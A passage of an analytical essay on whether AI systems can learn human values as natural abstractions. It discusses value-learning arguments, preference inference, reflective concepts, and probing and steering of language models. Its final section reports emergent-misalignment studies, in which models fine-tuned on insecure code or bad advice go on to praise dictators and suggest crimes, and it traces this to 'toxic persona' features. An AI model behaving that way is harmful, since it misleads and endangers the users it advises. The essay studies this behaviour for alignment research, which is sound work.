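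*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a question posted on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to an AI model that learns to predict the whole internet. Its author could not imagine a simpler ontology that predicts so much human behaviour without concepts like "betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness". People often talk about these things, even when they don't name them. The author accepts that the concepts are fuzzy and expects the model to learn them about as fuzzily as people do.

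This is a good argument that the model will learn what people mean by "fairness". However, fairness is one of the things people value, and a ranking also has to specify how much fairness matters when it conflicts with loyalty or mercy. A predictor would learn something about those trade-offs too, because people often argue about them, but it would mostly learn that different people settle them differently.

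### Whether people's goals are compact

People may not be goal-directed in the way the first premise requires. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human brains aren't structured to be true utility maximisers. On its account, human values are mainly social constructions that exist in the brain as webs of associations between words. They are only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger, and can change and direct behaviour independently of them. This undermines the idea that each person has a fixed goal, but it partly supports the argument from prediction, because a system that learned from human language would have direct evidence about those associations.

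Wentworth has also said that his approach doesn't require people to have a utility function. It only requires that whatever they do have can be specified with little extra description in a system that has already learned many natural abstractions, which makes the third premise the important one.

Compactness matters because it determines how many examples a system needs. Suppose the correct rule for sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable takes $K$ bits to describe. By a standard bound in learning theory, a learner that finds a $K$-bit rule consistent with

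$$m = \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

correctly labelled random examples has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error rate of 1% and a probability of 95%, a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 70,000 examples, while a rule of a million bits needs about 69 million. A system that already has concepts like "forest" can state the rule in far fewer bits, and it can learn those concepts from unlabelled observations, which are plentiful. This holds even if human values are not a natural abstraction, as long as they are fairly short when written in terms of natural abstractions. The bound does assume that the examples resemble the cases the system will face later, and that the labels are right.

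According to de Font-Reaulx, the description might be short because a person's values are rationally related to one another. Someone who values their health has a reason to value clean water, so a system that learned the first value could infer the second.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, doubts that anyone could separate human values from the rest of a system as a compact object. In *The AI is the model*, he points out that his desire to go to the gym makes sense only in a description of the world that contains him, the gym and the act of going. It isn't a desire for any particular arrangement of atoms. His values therefore depend on most of his world model. A function that used them to rate every possible history of the world would be far too big to build or use. A usable version would have to keep using the system's model of Steiner and his surroundings, so it would amount to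 more or less the entire system.

Steiner's objection is a stronger argument against extracting a module labelled "human values" and plugging it into a different AI system than against using the values inside the system that learned them. A short rule that refers to a thousand other concepts is useless without those concepts, but the original system already has them.

Combining people's values causes further trouble. Suppose each of three councillors has a perfectly compact ranking of what to do with a piece of land:

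| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Forest | Housing | Farmland |
| Ben | Housing | Farmland | Forest |
| Cara | Farmland | Forest | Housing |

Suppose a majority of voters prefers forest to housing, a majority prefers housing to farmland, and a majority prefers farmland to forest. A system could predict every vote correctly, but the votes don't determine an overall best choice, because each option loses to another. Choosing one requires a rule for combining rankings, and different reasonable rules give different answers. Combining the values of all humans raises the same problem, so a system could represent each person's values without having a single variable for humanity's values.

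### Rival summaries of the same behaviour

Even a single person's behaviour has several possible summaries. One sceptic on LessWrong argued that trees really exist, while "human values" is a descriptive tool that psychologists invented in the twentieth century. An AI system could equally well describe people in terms of drives, desires or ethical norms, and might find a description that compresses their behaviour better than any of these. Wentworth replied that people recognised each other as wanting things long before psychologists existed. He took people's ability to discuss wants without a formal definition as evidence that the concept is natural.

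The sceptic's next example shows how hard the concept is to define. A man who is fasting wants to eat but has decided not to, and he would prefer a household robot to act on his decision. Wentworth answered that he was using "want" in a broader sense and that both of them were trying to refer to the same thing. He also warned against a robot that cares only about decisions, because they don't contain enough information to determine a person's values. A good predictor would represent both the man's hunger and his decision, since both help predict him, but its accuracy wouldn't establish which of the two is his values.

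People's professed values are another candidate. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth separates what people actually value from "Goodness", meaning whatever people tell one another they should value. He suggests that people can find their own values by imagining things and noticing which ones make them feel yearning. A gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality may feel ashamed of his attraction to men, but the attraction remains. Wentworth concedes that this method may not be tracking a single thing, and that nobody really knows what human values are, or even whether they are "A Thing at all".

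Commenters on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* thought that feelings of yearning were closer to desires than to values. One of them counts helping sick friends among his values, but feels mostly annoyance when he imagines driving over with their groceries. Another described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of clothing because older teenagers wear it, but rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. Both ideas came from other people, but she has made only the first her own. Wentworth agreed that an idea from other people becomes part of someone's values once it produces the feeling of yearning by itself.

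A harder example was a sadist who enjoys torturing animals but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, the sadist's values favour torture, although he may have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. The commenter who raised the case thought that many people would reject that conclusion, and that the sadist might need to do much more philosophy to work out his real values.

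These disagreements matter to an engineer because an AI system would act differently depending on which concept of human values it followed. It would offer the man dinner if it served his yearnings but not if it served his decisions. If people who have thought about the question for years can't agree on which concept they mean by "human values", they can't check whether a system has learned the right one.

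### Too many natural abstractions

The usual worry about alignment through natural abstractions is that human values might not be a natural abstraction. Steiner has pointed out that there could also be too many natural abstractions that fit the name. People have many ways of talking about people, each with its own concepts, and they call more than one of those concepts "human values". If one of them is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. An engineer would then have to choose examples very carefully to pick out the intended concept from many similar ones.

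A system may also learn only some of the available concepts. Steiner notes that once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, it gains little from finding a second. Which concept of human values it learns could therefore depend on chance factors in training, such as its random initial weights.

A published reply argued that this isn't necessarily a big obstacle, because some abstractions are more natural than others. On this view, a concept is more natural when efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and a good model of the world can represent it more simply. AI systems will tend to use the most natural version of a concept, so an engineer mostly has to worry about that one. The reply's author said he was unsure of this, and guessed that the most natural version would be a compressed variable underlying the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue,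 rather than those values themselves.

One commenter replied that the problem remains even if this guess is correct, since the system would learn a different concept from the one people wanted. That seems right. Ranking the concepts by naturalness could help predict which one a system will use, but it gives no reason to think that the most useful concept for prediction is also the safest to optimise. An election forecaster might do best with a concept of values that included people's prejudices and short tempers, but few voters would want a powerful AI system to promote those.

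### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that even if an AI system knew exactly what someone would do in every possible situation, that knowledge would not determine what the person wants. They also argued that a general preference for simple explanations would not solve the problem.

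They describe a person with three objects. The policy $\pi$ gives the person's action in every situation. The reward function $R$ gives how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns wants into actions, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation of the person is a pair $(p, R)$ that produces the right behaviour:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any reward function $R$ can be part of such a pair, because we can choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ regardless of $R$.

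For a small case, take a woman called Dana who never smokes at home and always smokes at parties. At least five explanations fit everything she does:

| What Dana wants | How she chooses | What a helpful AI system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Never to smoke | Rationally at home, but she gives in to social pressure at parties | Help her to abstain at parties |
| Exactly what she does | Rationally | Leave things as they are |
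| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| The opposite of what she does | She always picks the option she likes less | Get her to smoke at home and abstain at parties |
| Always to smoke | She picks the option she likes less at home, and gives in to social pressure at parties | Get her to smoke everywhere |

If Dana has a preference in each situation, there are four possible combinations. We couldn't rule out any of them no matter how many parties we watched her at, because they all lead to the same predictions about every party.

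Most people would reject some of these explanations as absurd, and might expect a preference for simplicity to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program for the explanation in which Dana wants nothing needs her policy and a few extra lines. And any explanation $(p, R)$ already contains her policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So for some small constants $c$ and $c'$,

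$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p, R) + c',$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always outputs $\pi$, and 0 is the reward function of someone who wants nothing. No explanation can be much simpler than this one. The same reasoning covers the explanation in which Dana wants exactly what she does, and the one in which she wants the exact opposite.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they could not prove because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Such a definition would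 probably solve the problem by itself.

They did prove that simplicity can't reliably tell the sensible explanation from its mirror image. If $(p, R)$ fits Dana's behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which she wants the opposite and her planner works against what she wants. The two programs differ by only a couple of minus signs, but even a small difference in length can matter. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would treat a 10-bit difference as odds of about 1,000 to 1. However, the choice of programming language can make either explanation the shorter one, so the odds won't necessarily favour the true one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because the explanation in which Dana wants nothing runs as fast as her policy does.

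Looking inside a person's head might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Another possibility is that she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and thinks he has the tens because he is playing confidently. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. However, we would face the pointers problem again, because we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" really was about the cards, and human brains don't have labels.

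Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't refute the premise, in the argument from prediction, that good predictors represent goals. They assume that the system already has the person's complete policy, but a real predictor has only limited data and has to guess what people will do in new situations. The concept of a goal helps a great deal with those guesses, as it does with the commuter.

It does limit what an engineer can conclude from finding such a representation. By the standard used for natural latents, $R$ and $-R$ are the same concept, because each determines the other. Two systems could therefore share exactly the same concept of Dana's preferences even if one helped her quit smoking and the other bought her cigarettes. If the sign were the only ambiguity, a few reliable examples would settle it. Choosing between explanations that disagree about which of her actions are mistakes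 would take many more, and somebody has to decide what counts as a reliable example.

People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observed behaviour alone. An AI system that predicted people well would also learn to predict the judgements, including that most people would say Dana wants to quit. Its designers could then tell it to trust what people say about one another's preferences. That instruction would itself be a normative assumption, and a risky one, because the judgements vary between cultures and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

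## Concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them

People who watch Dana smoke at parties can agree that she wants to quit, and they can do so partly because their brains are like hers. An AI system doesn't have such a brain. In a June 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky explained why he thinks this matters far more for some concepts than for others.

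He expected an AI system's ontology to overlap with ours in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and it wouldn't have surprised him to find that the system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts of actions and of what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that mix in facts about the system's own internals. He thought human values and corrigibility both depended heavily on such facts.

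Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand". A person finds a proof easy if following it takes little effort. An AI system may have nothing like effort, so it may not have this concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them, or only distinguish what it can predict from what it can't. But Yudkowsky thought "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a translation.

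Yudkowsky's position here is milder than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that an AI system is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". A commenter who compared the two passages couldn't tell whether he had changed his mind or was just more careful in conversation. A former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee remembered him as fairly optimistic, even then, that a concept like carbon atoms in diamond would stay stable. So Yudkowsky and Wentworth may agree about diamonds and disagree mainly about concepts like kindness.

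### What makes a concept reflective

A reflective concept is one whose boundary depends on facts about the mind that uses it. Yudkowsky thinks most people don't notice this dependence because they treat the boundary as a feature of the world. For example, someone who finishes a crossword in five minutes calls it easy, as if easiness were a property of the puzzle alone.

A reply to a reader's request for examples in the thread listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Another commenter objected to "marriage". If a couple gets a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say they were never married, while the commenter would say they were. People have also disagreed about whether two men can be married to each other.

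The objection shows that marriage depends on human minds, since there would be no marriages without people's laws and customs. But marriage doesn't depend on the speaker's mind in the way that "appealing" does. An alien with no customs of its own could work out from parish registers and court records who was married under each set of rules, but it couldn't work out what is appealing without knowing whose tastes were meant.

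Concepts that depend on the mind using them look less difficult to learn once someone specifies which mind is meant. Let $E(x, m)$ be the effort a mind $m$ needs to understand $x$. A person who calls a book easy usually means that $E(x, m)$ is low when $x$ is the book and $m$ is that person or someone similar. An AI system that substitutes itself for $m$ gets a different set of easy books, or no answer, but it can instead keep $m$ fixed as a human reader. Similarly, two people on the phone mean different places by "near me", but each can work out what the other means.

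One commenter doubted that human values were especially reflective, since we can describe what an animal species values along with the rest of its behaviour. The reply was that people care a great deal about their own experiences, such as delight and pain, and about having some control over their futures, whereas a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the world has a goal that concerns the robot itself only if it is blue. This shows that many human values are about minds, but that alone doesn't prevent an outsider from learning them, since a vet can learn what hurts a horse.

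### Learning the boundary from outside

The main reply to Yudkowsky extends the argument from prediction. Human values do depend on what goes on inside people, but all human behavior does too, so a system that predicts behavior well must model those inner facts anyway. Another commenter imagined meeting an intelligent alien species and thought that a person could, in principle, learn what the aliens found easy to understand, what they valued and what they considered ethical. People usually judge one another by asking what they would think in the other's place, but a system can make predictions without doing this.

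"Easy to understand" supports this reply rather well. In 1948 Rudolf Flesch published a formula that scores English prose using the average number of words per sentence, $w$, and of syllables per word, $s$:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,w - 84.6\,s.$$

A text that scores above 90 on the Flesch reading-ease formula counts as very easy. A pocket calculator can work out the score without effort or understanding. But the formula is crude. "All that is is not all that can be" scores about 113, yet most readers have to read it twice. A better predictor would include more facts about people, such as how many words they can hold in mind, but it still wouldn't need to find any text easy itself.

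The difficulty of a text for human readers may be close to a natural latent. If we test a page on two groups of 500 readers from the same population, their average scores will be about the same, so we can estimate the page's difficulty from either group. A text's appeal is much further from being a natural latent, because groups from different cultures may like different things.

One commenter suggested that a system with no concept of what people find easy would be bad at persuading them, since it might choose arguments too complicated for them to follow. A system that has to explain or persuade is therefore under pressure to learn the boundary between what people find easy and hard, even if it uses different boundaries for its own problems.

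The same reply is weaker for values, because it assumes there is a definite fact about people for the predictor to find. A sceptic in the thread thought a very capable system could predict people without determining what they want. Similarly, we can operate a thermostat without deciding whether it wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees. The response was that people differ from thermostats because some situations, including ones that never happen, really would satisfy or frustrate their goals.

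That is true of clear cases, such as being set on fire. In unclear cases, such as Dana's smoking, the behaviour fits more than one account of what the person wants. We can measure how long someone takes to read a page, but there is no agreed way to measure what a person wants overall.

One defender of the reply from prediction also expected, with less confidence, that a good predictor would represent what people would come to value after more thought. He could partly foresee what his young cousin would care about when older, and found this useful. He added that students' mistakes on a maths problem are easier to predict if you know the correct answer. Similarly, a system could better predict people's fumbling attempts to describe their ideals if it knew what they were trying to describe.

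The maths problem has an answer independent of the students, but one objector denied that the same holds for human ideals. He thought that neither people's stated wants nor their idealised ones formed a coherent whole that would extend to very unfamiliar circumstances. The defender had allowed for problems with several valid answers, where it helps to know the range, which seems a sensible concession. A predictor may represent several conclusions a person could reach on reflection, but an engineer who hoped for one concept of what the person really wants would then have to choose among them.

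### How different a mind can be

Yudkowsky's objection seems to apply to people too. One commenter pointed out that no two brains are the same, so "be helpful" must mean slightly different things to any two people, and asked whether a powerful human assistant would therefore be as dangerous as an AI system. Another participant answered that human brains share nearly the same design. A person might judge a task by the willpower it needs, while an AI system might judge it by electricity or computing time. A third added that the system would have different senses and ways of acting.

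The first commenter accepted that the difference was a matter of degree and asked how much was too much, but nobody in the thread gave a figure. Human cases suggest that an outsider can learn a good deal. Someone born deaf can learn that drilling at midnight is too loud for the neighbours, although nothing has ever sounded loud to her. But she knows from experience what it is like to be woken up. An AI system might have to learn about noise, sleep and annoyance without having experienced any of them.

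### Wentworth's answer

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2024. He thought it obvious that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally the way people do. He thought, though not confidently, that even a nonhuman mind might find "easy for a human to understand" a natural concept for predicting people. If so, the system would have the human concept but use it very differently.

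A student uses "easy to understand" to decide which chapter to read first and when to ask for help. An AI system might use the same concept only to predict which chapter the student will skip. Wentworth concluded that we can't rely on our intuitions about people to predict how a system will use such a concept. He thought engineers might still use the concept for alignment, as long as they didn't expect the system to "magically care about" it. A similar point came up in the thread about actors, who can play a serial killer convincingly by drawing on a rough model of the urge to kill, without feeling it.

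This answer fits Wentworth's wider plan, which *The Plan 2025 Update* describes as understanding abstraction well enough to search an AI system's internal concepts for a good target, and then making the system aim at it. The concept can be anywhere in the system, but engineers also need to understand the parts that would act on it. One commenter took the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's real worry to be that engineers could find the concept of a good life in a system's world model and still be unable to tell whether the system was making plans about it, revising it or doing nothing with it.

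Wentworth also tried to avoid the problem. He wants to use a strong AI system first for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded human minds, and usually doesn't imagine instructing it in ordinary language. He thought such tasks shouldn't need many reflective concepts. That may be right about the central part of the task, but the instructions would probably also have to rule out harm to people, and it isn't obvious that anyone can define harm without referring to what people mind.

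Wentworth came to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective after all. Yudkowsky had described it by asking an AI to imagine building another AI while prone to errors, and to consider how it would want the new AI to behave. This description depends heavily on the mind doing the imagining, but the behaviour it describes may not. Similarly, "whatever I would order here" depends on the speaker, but it may refer to a dish that anyone could call "the lentil soup". Wentworth thought there might be a direct description of corrigible behaviour, if corrigibility has a simple core at all. This argument is much harder to make for human values, because nobody has a short description of them that doesn't refer to people.

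Yudkowsky had guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably make a system pursue any goal its builders choose. Wentworth doubted that guess because he, like Yudkowsky, doesn't expect ordinary training to do this.

### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

Long before anyone asked this question about AI systems, philosophers were debating a very similar one about evaluative concepts like "cruel", which both describe an act and condemn it. Many had assumed that we could split such a concept into a description of the act and an attitude of disapproval. If so, someone who didn't disapprove of cruelty at all could still learn the description and sort acts correctly.

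In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell questioned whether all cruel acts must share a feature that we could pick out without understanding why people object to cruelty. He accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, for instance in what the person did or intended. But it doesn't follow that all cruel acts have such a feature in common. Described in neutral terms, they might be just a long list that an outsider wouldn't know how to continue. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts.

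Acts that seem cruel can have little in common physically. For example, a teacher reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class, a boy pulls the wings off a fly, and a woman lets her elderly father believe she will visit on Sunday because she enjoys picturing him at the window. A surgeon who sets a broken leg on a mountainside without anaesthetic causes more pain than any of them, but nobody calls her cruel.

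An outsider might propose that an act is cruel if it causes suffering and the person doing it enjoys the suffering or doesn't care enough about it. This rule gets all four cases right, but it doesn't say how much concern is enough. Two people may agree on how much a punishment hurts and what the judge was thinking, and still disagree about whether it is cruel. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but a year earlier Congress had prescribed up to 39 lashes for theft. Most Americans today would call that cruel. To know how much concern is enough, the outsider needs to know something about the outlook of the people who use the word "cruel".

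Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that anyone who has learned the concept "cruel" must have picked up a pattern in the acts it covers, even if nobody can state that pattern. A child hears the word applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it to new ones, mostly as other people do. If the acts had no pattern in common, the child could not learn from those examples how to judge new cases.

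Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose we describe each act in 1,000 bits, or about twenty words. There are then $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible descriptions, while a human brain has at most around $10^{15}$ connections. Nobody could store a separate verdict for each description, so a person who can judge any of them must be using something far shorter than a list. If we count an act as cruel when some competent judge would say so, then

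$$K(\text{cruel}) \;\le\; K(\text{judge}) + c,$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $K(\text{judge})$ is the length for a program that gives the judge's verdicts, and $c$ is a small constant.

The inequality is compatible with McDowell's view, because the shortest program for "cruel" might be nearly as long as the program for the judge. The pattern would then consist mostly of facts about how people react, and whether it counts as visible from outside would depend on whether the outsider may study the people as well as the acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the pattern must exist, but McDowell may still be right that nobody would find it by examining acts alone, and the case of the lashes makes this plausible.

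McDowell claimed that the outsider has to try to make sense of people's disapproval, not that the outsider has to share it. A system that learned about people's concerns in order to predict them would be doing at least part of that, so his argument counts mainly against a system that classifies acts without modelling people. It also counts against the hope that minds with no interest in humans would form the concept "cruel" on their own.

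Relying on people's reactions has a drawback, which one commenter illustrated with the system that models everything as quantum fields. During training, a real person approves or disapproves, and the system can learn to predict these verdicts perfectly. It might do so by modelling the person's beliefs, or by tracking the sound waves where the person stands or the contents of a computer's memory. After training, the system acts in situations that nobody judges. It then has no actual verdict to predict about whether a person would call an action cruel, and it falls back on whatever it was tracking during training.

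Another participant found this far-fetched. He pointed out that developers routinely test a model on examples they kept out of training, and that training on huge amounts of English should strongly push a system to learn a good translation into human concepts. A model that failed on new data would also cost its company money, so the company would want to fix it. The first commenter answered that the held-out examples, like the training examples, come from situations where somebody supplied a verdict, so testing on them can't show what happens without one.

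The objection applies most strongly to the quantum system. A realistic system has to compress what it learns, and a model of what people object to is much more compact than a map of air pressure. But compression doesn't guarantee that the system will apply "cruel" to new cases as people would, since even two children who agree on every example their parents gave them can grow up to disagree about whether zoos are cruel.

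### Why humans are kind

Soares argued in *Niceness is Unnatural* (2022) that human kindness came about through an accident of history. Our ancestors did better if they cooperated, but they couldn't calculate the long-term benefits of treating others well. Evolution gave them, as a shortcut, feelings that made them care about one another directly. Soares was replying to people who hope that AI systems will turn out kind because humans did, or because kindness helps any group of minds to cooperate.

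A mind that can do the calculation doesn't need the shortcut, because it can keep its promises only for as long as it benefits. It might behave just like a kind person in a village where everyone knows everyone. But if each promised a dying friend to look after his dog and no one else heard, only the kind person would keep the promise. Soares also thinks evolution could have found many other mechanisms with the same benefits, few of which would have felt much like compassion.

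This argument is about what a system will want, and the system could still have an excellent concept of kindness. But if kindness is a solution that human evolution happened to find, minds in a world without people would have less reason to form the concept. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* made a similar point about awe and laughter, and added that an AI system might eventually form concepts of these emotions without understanding how they feel from the inside. That may not matter much for predicting who will laugh at a joke. People can test the joke on themselves, and a system that can't do this would need a good enough model of people instead.

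Soares's history is less decisive against a system that learns from people, because its training material already contains the result of humans evolving kindness in small bands. A child who grows up among kind people can become kind without repeating the evolution of the species, although the child starts with a human brain. The origin of human kindness doesn't settle whether training can pass on the motive to be kind as well as the vocabulary.

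## How language models represent human values

Language models learn from a large amount of human writing about kindness, cruelty, loyalty and most other things people care about, so they are the existing AI systems most likely to have a concept of human values. Researchers can also examine and change their internal states, which provides evidence unavailable from thought experiments about quantum simulators or aliens.

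### Probing and steering

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a representation called its activation. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, so that text involving courage, for example, has activations further along the "courage" direction than other text.

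Probing is a way to look for such a direction. A researcher takes text in which somebody has labelled how strongly each token relates to courage, then trains a very simple program, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe computes the score

$$P(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction and $b$ is a constant. If the probe also predicts the labels for new text, the activations contain information about courage, or at least about something that goes along with it. A probe can make the same kind of mistake as the program that was supposed to detect tanks and detected sunny weather.

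Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model is working:

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\, w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If the model makes bolder choices when $\alpha$ is positive and more timid ones when $\alpha$ is negative, the direction affects its choices. The researcher has to keep the change fairly small, because a large one can make the model incoherent.

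### Ten values in six models

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It tested whether what a model learns about a value in the abstract carries over to concrete situations. The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. For patriotism, one sentence was about how it unites diverse populations, and an unrelated one described children playing by a pond. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how much that word brought the value to mind. The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 90% of this data and kept the one that predicted best, which usually came from the middle layers.

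In all six models, the probe for a value scored text about that value significantly higher than text about the other values. This held for the remaining explanations, for stories about concrete events, and for the models' reasoning about situations that called for a decision. For the stories, the scores also agreed well with the ratings of three more advanced models.

The result for stories is the most informative, because a story can involve a value without naming it. For example, children who spend hours deciphering an old diary are curious even if the narrator never uses the word. The result for decisions is weaker than it looks, because the answers may often have named the value outright. To get reasoning they could apply the probes to, the researchers asked each model to analyse the situation "only from the perspective of human-value".

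Steering changed how the models judged events. In one story, a baker always adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders because his own son is in the military. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story wasn't directly related to patriotism, but when steered strongly towards patriotism, it answered that it was. Steering also changed the models' decisions. In one situation, a student's friend comes from a country on bad terms with the student's own and wants to talk about the conflict over dinner. Llama 3 8B chose to discuss it openly, but when steered towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the good side of the student's country.

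When the text was an abstract description of a value, however, steering had no significant effect on whether the model judged it relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts are stable anchors, which steering can't easily move. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the abstract descriptions were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the researchers had removed such clear cases from the other two tests. If steering always adds the same amount to the log odds, an amount that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99.9% only to about 99.96%, a change too small to notice.

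A smaller problem with the decision test is that it counts the letters the models choose. In one situation, a waiter offers a free dessert to someone who is already full. Without any steering, Llama 3 8B picked the letter for accepting the dessert but wrote out the option of declining it. So a shift in the letters chosen may not always mean a shift in what the model recommends.

BACH-V provides reasonable evidence that small language models represent several of the things people value and connect them with concrete situations. It provides much weaker evidence about human values themselves. The event test measured whether a story was judged to be related to a value, and people can recognise patriotism in a story without approving of it. No test compared how the models and people trade off one value against another. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, so the probes found GPT-4o's concept of courage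 or equality, which may differ from the one people would endorse.

### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

A different experiment seemed to show that a model treats many kinds of bad conduct as related. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

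The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model specialised for code, and did not arise when the training code was secure.

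One of Betley's controls used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding to the intent behind the code as well as to the code itself, since it is wrong to secretly give a customer unsafe code but not to show it to a class.

The control worked less well when Nadaf repeated it on a smaller Qwen model. After training on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was not educational, but this difference didn't show up in what the model later wrote. So there is some doubt about how generally models respond to intent.

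The basic effect is much better established. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced it by training models on insecure code, and then on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

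Wang and colleagues got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so safety training isn't the only source of the link between different kinds of bad conduct. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains far less information than a written example, yet rewarding bad answers in one field still made models misbehave in others. They concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

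The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In the model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health has no obvious connection with computer security.

### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed in the models using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of features from a long list. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

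The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had given any misaligned answers in the tests.

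Many of the other features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and scathing reviews. These make more sense as styles of writing that predict bad advice than as parts of a concept of bad conduct. On the internet, bad advice often appears in satirical columns and film villains' speeches.

According to the researchers, a model learns many characters from its training text because knowing who is speaking helps to predict the next words. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes some of the unpleasant characters more active, since they are likely to give such advice. They also do other unpleasant things, so the model does too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the characters come from. It identifies features with similar effects in four open models and traces them to web documents that told stories about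 villains, domination and harmful agency.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any fine-tuning on bad examples. He gave a Qwen model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer's wording was identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In four unrelated fields, including code, these differences lay largely in the same few directions. The overlap was 0.513, where 1 would be complete agreement and random directions would give 0.0008.

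He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while continually removing those directions from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions represent only the broader misalignment. The experiment also tested only one model.

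### Whether there is one direction for misalignment

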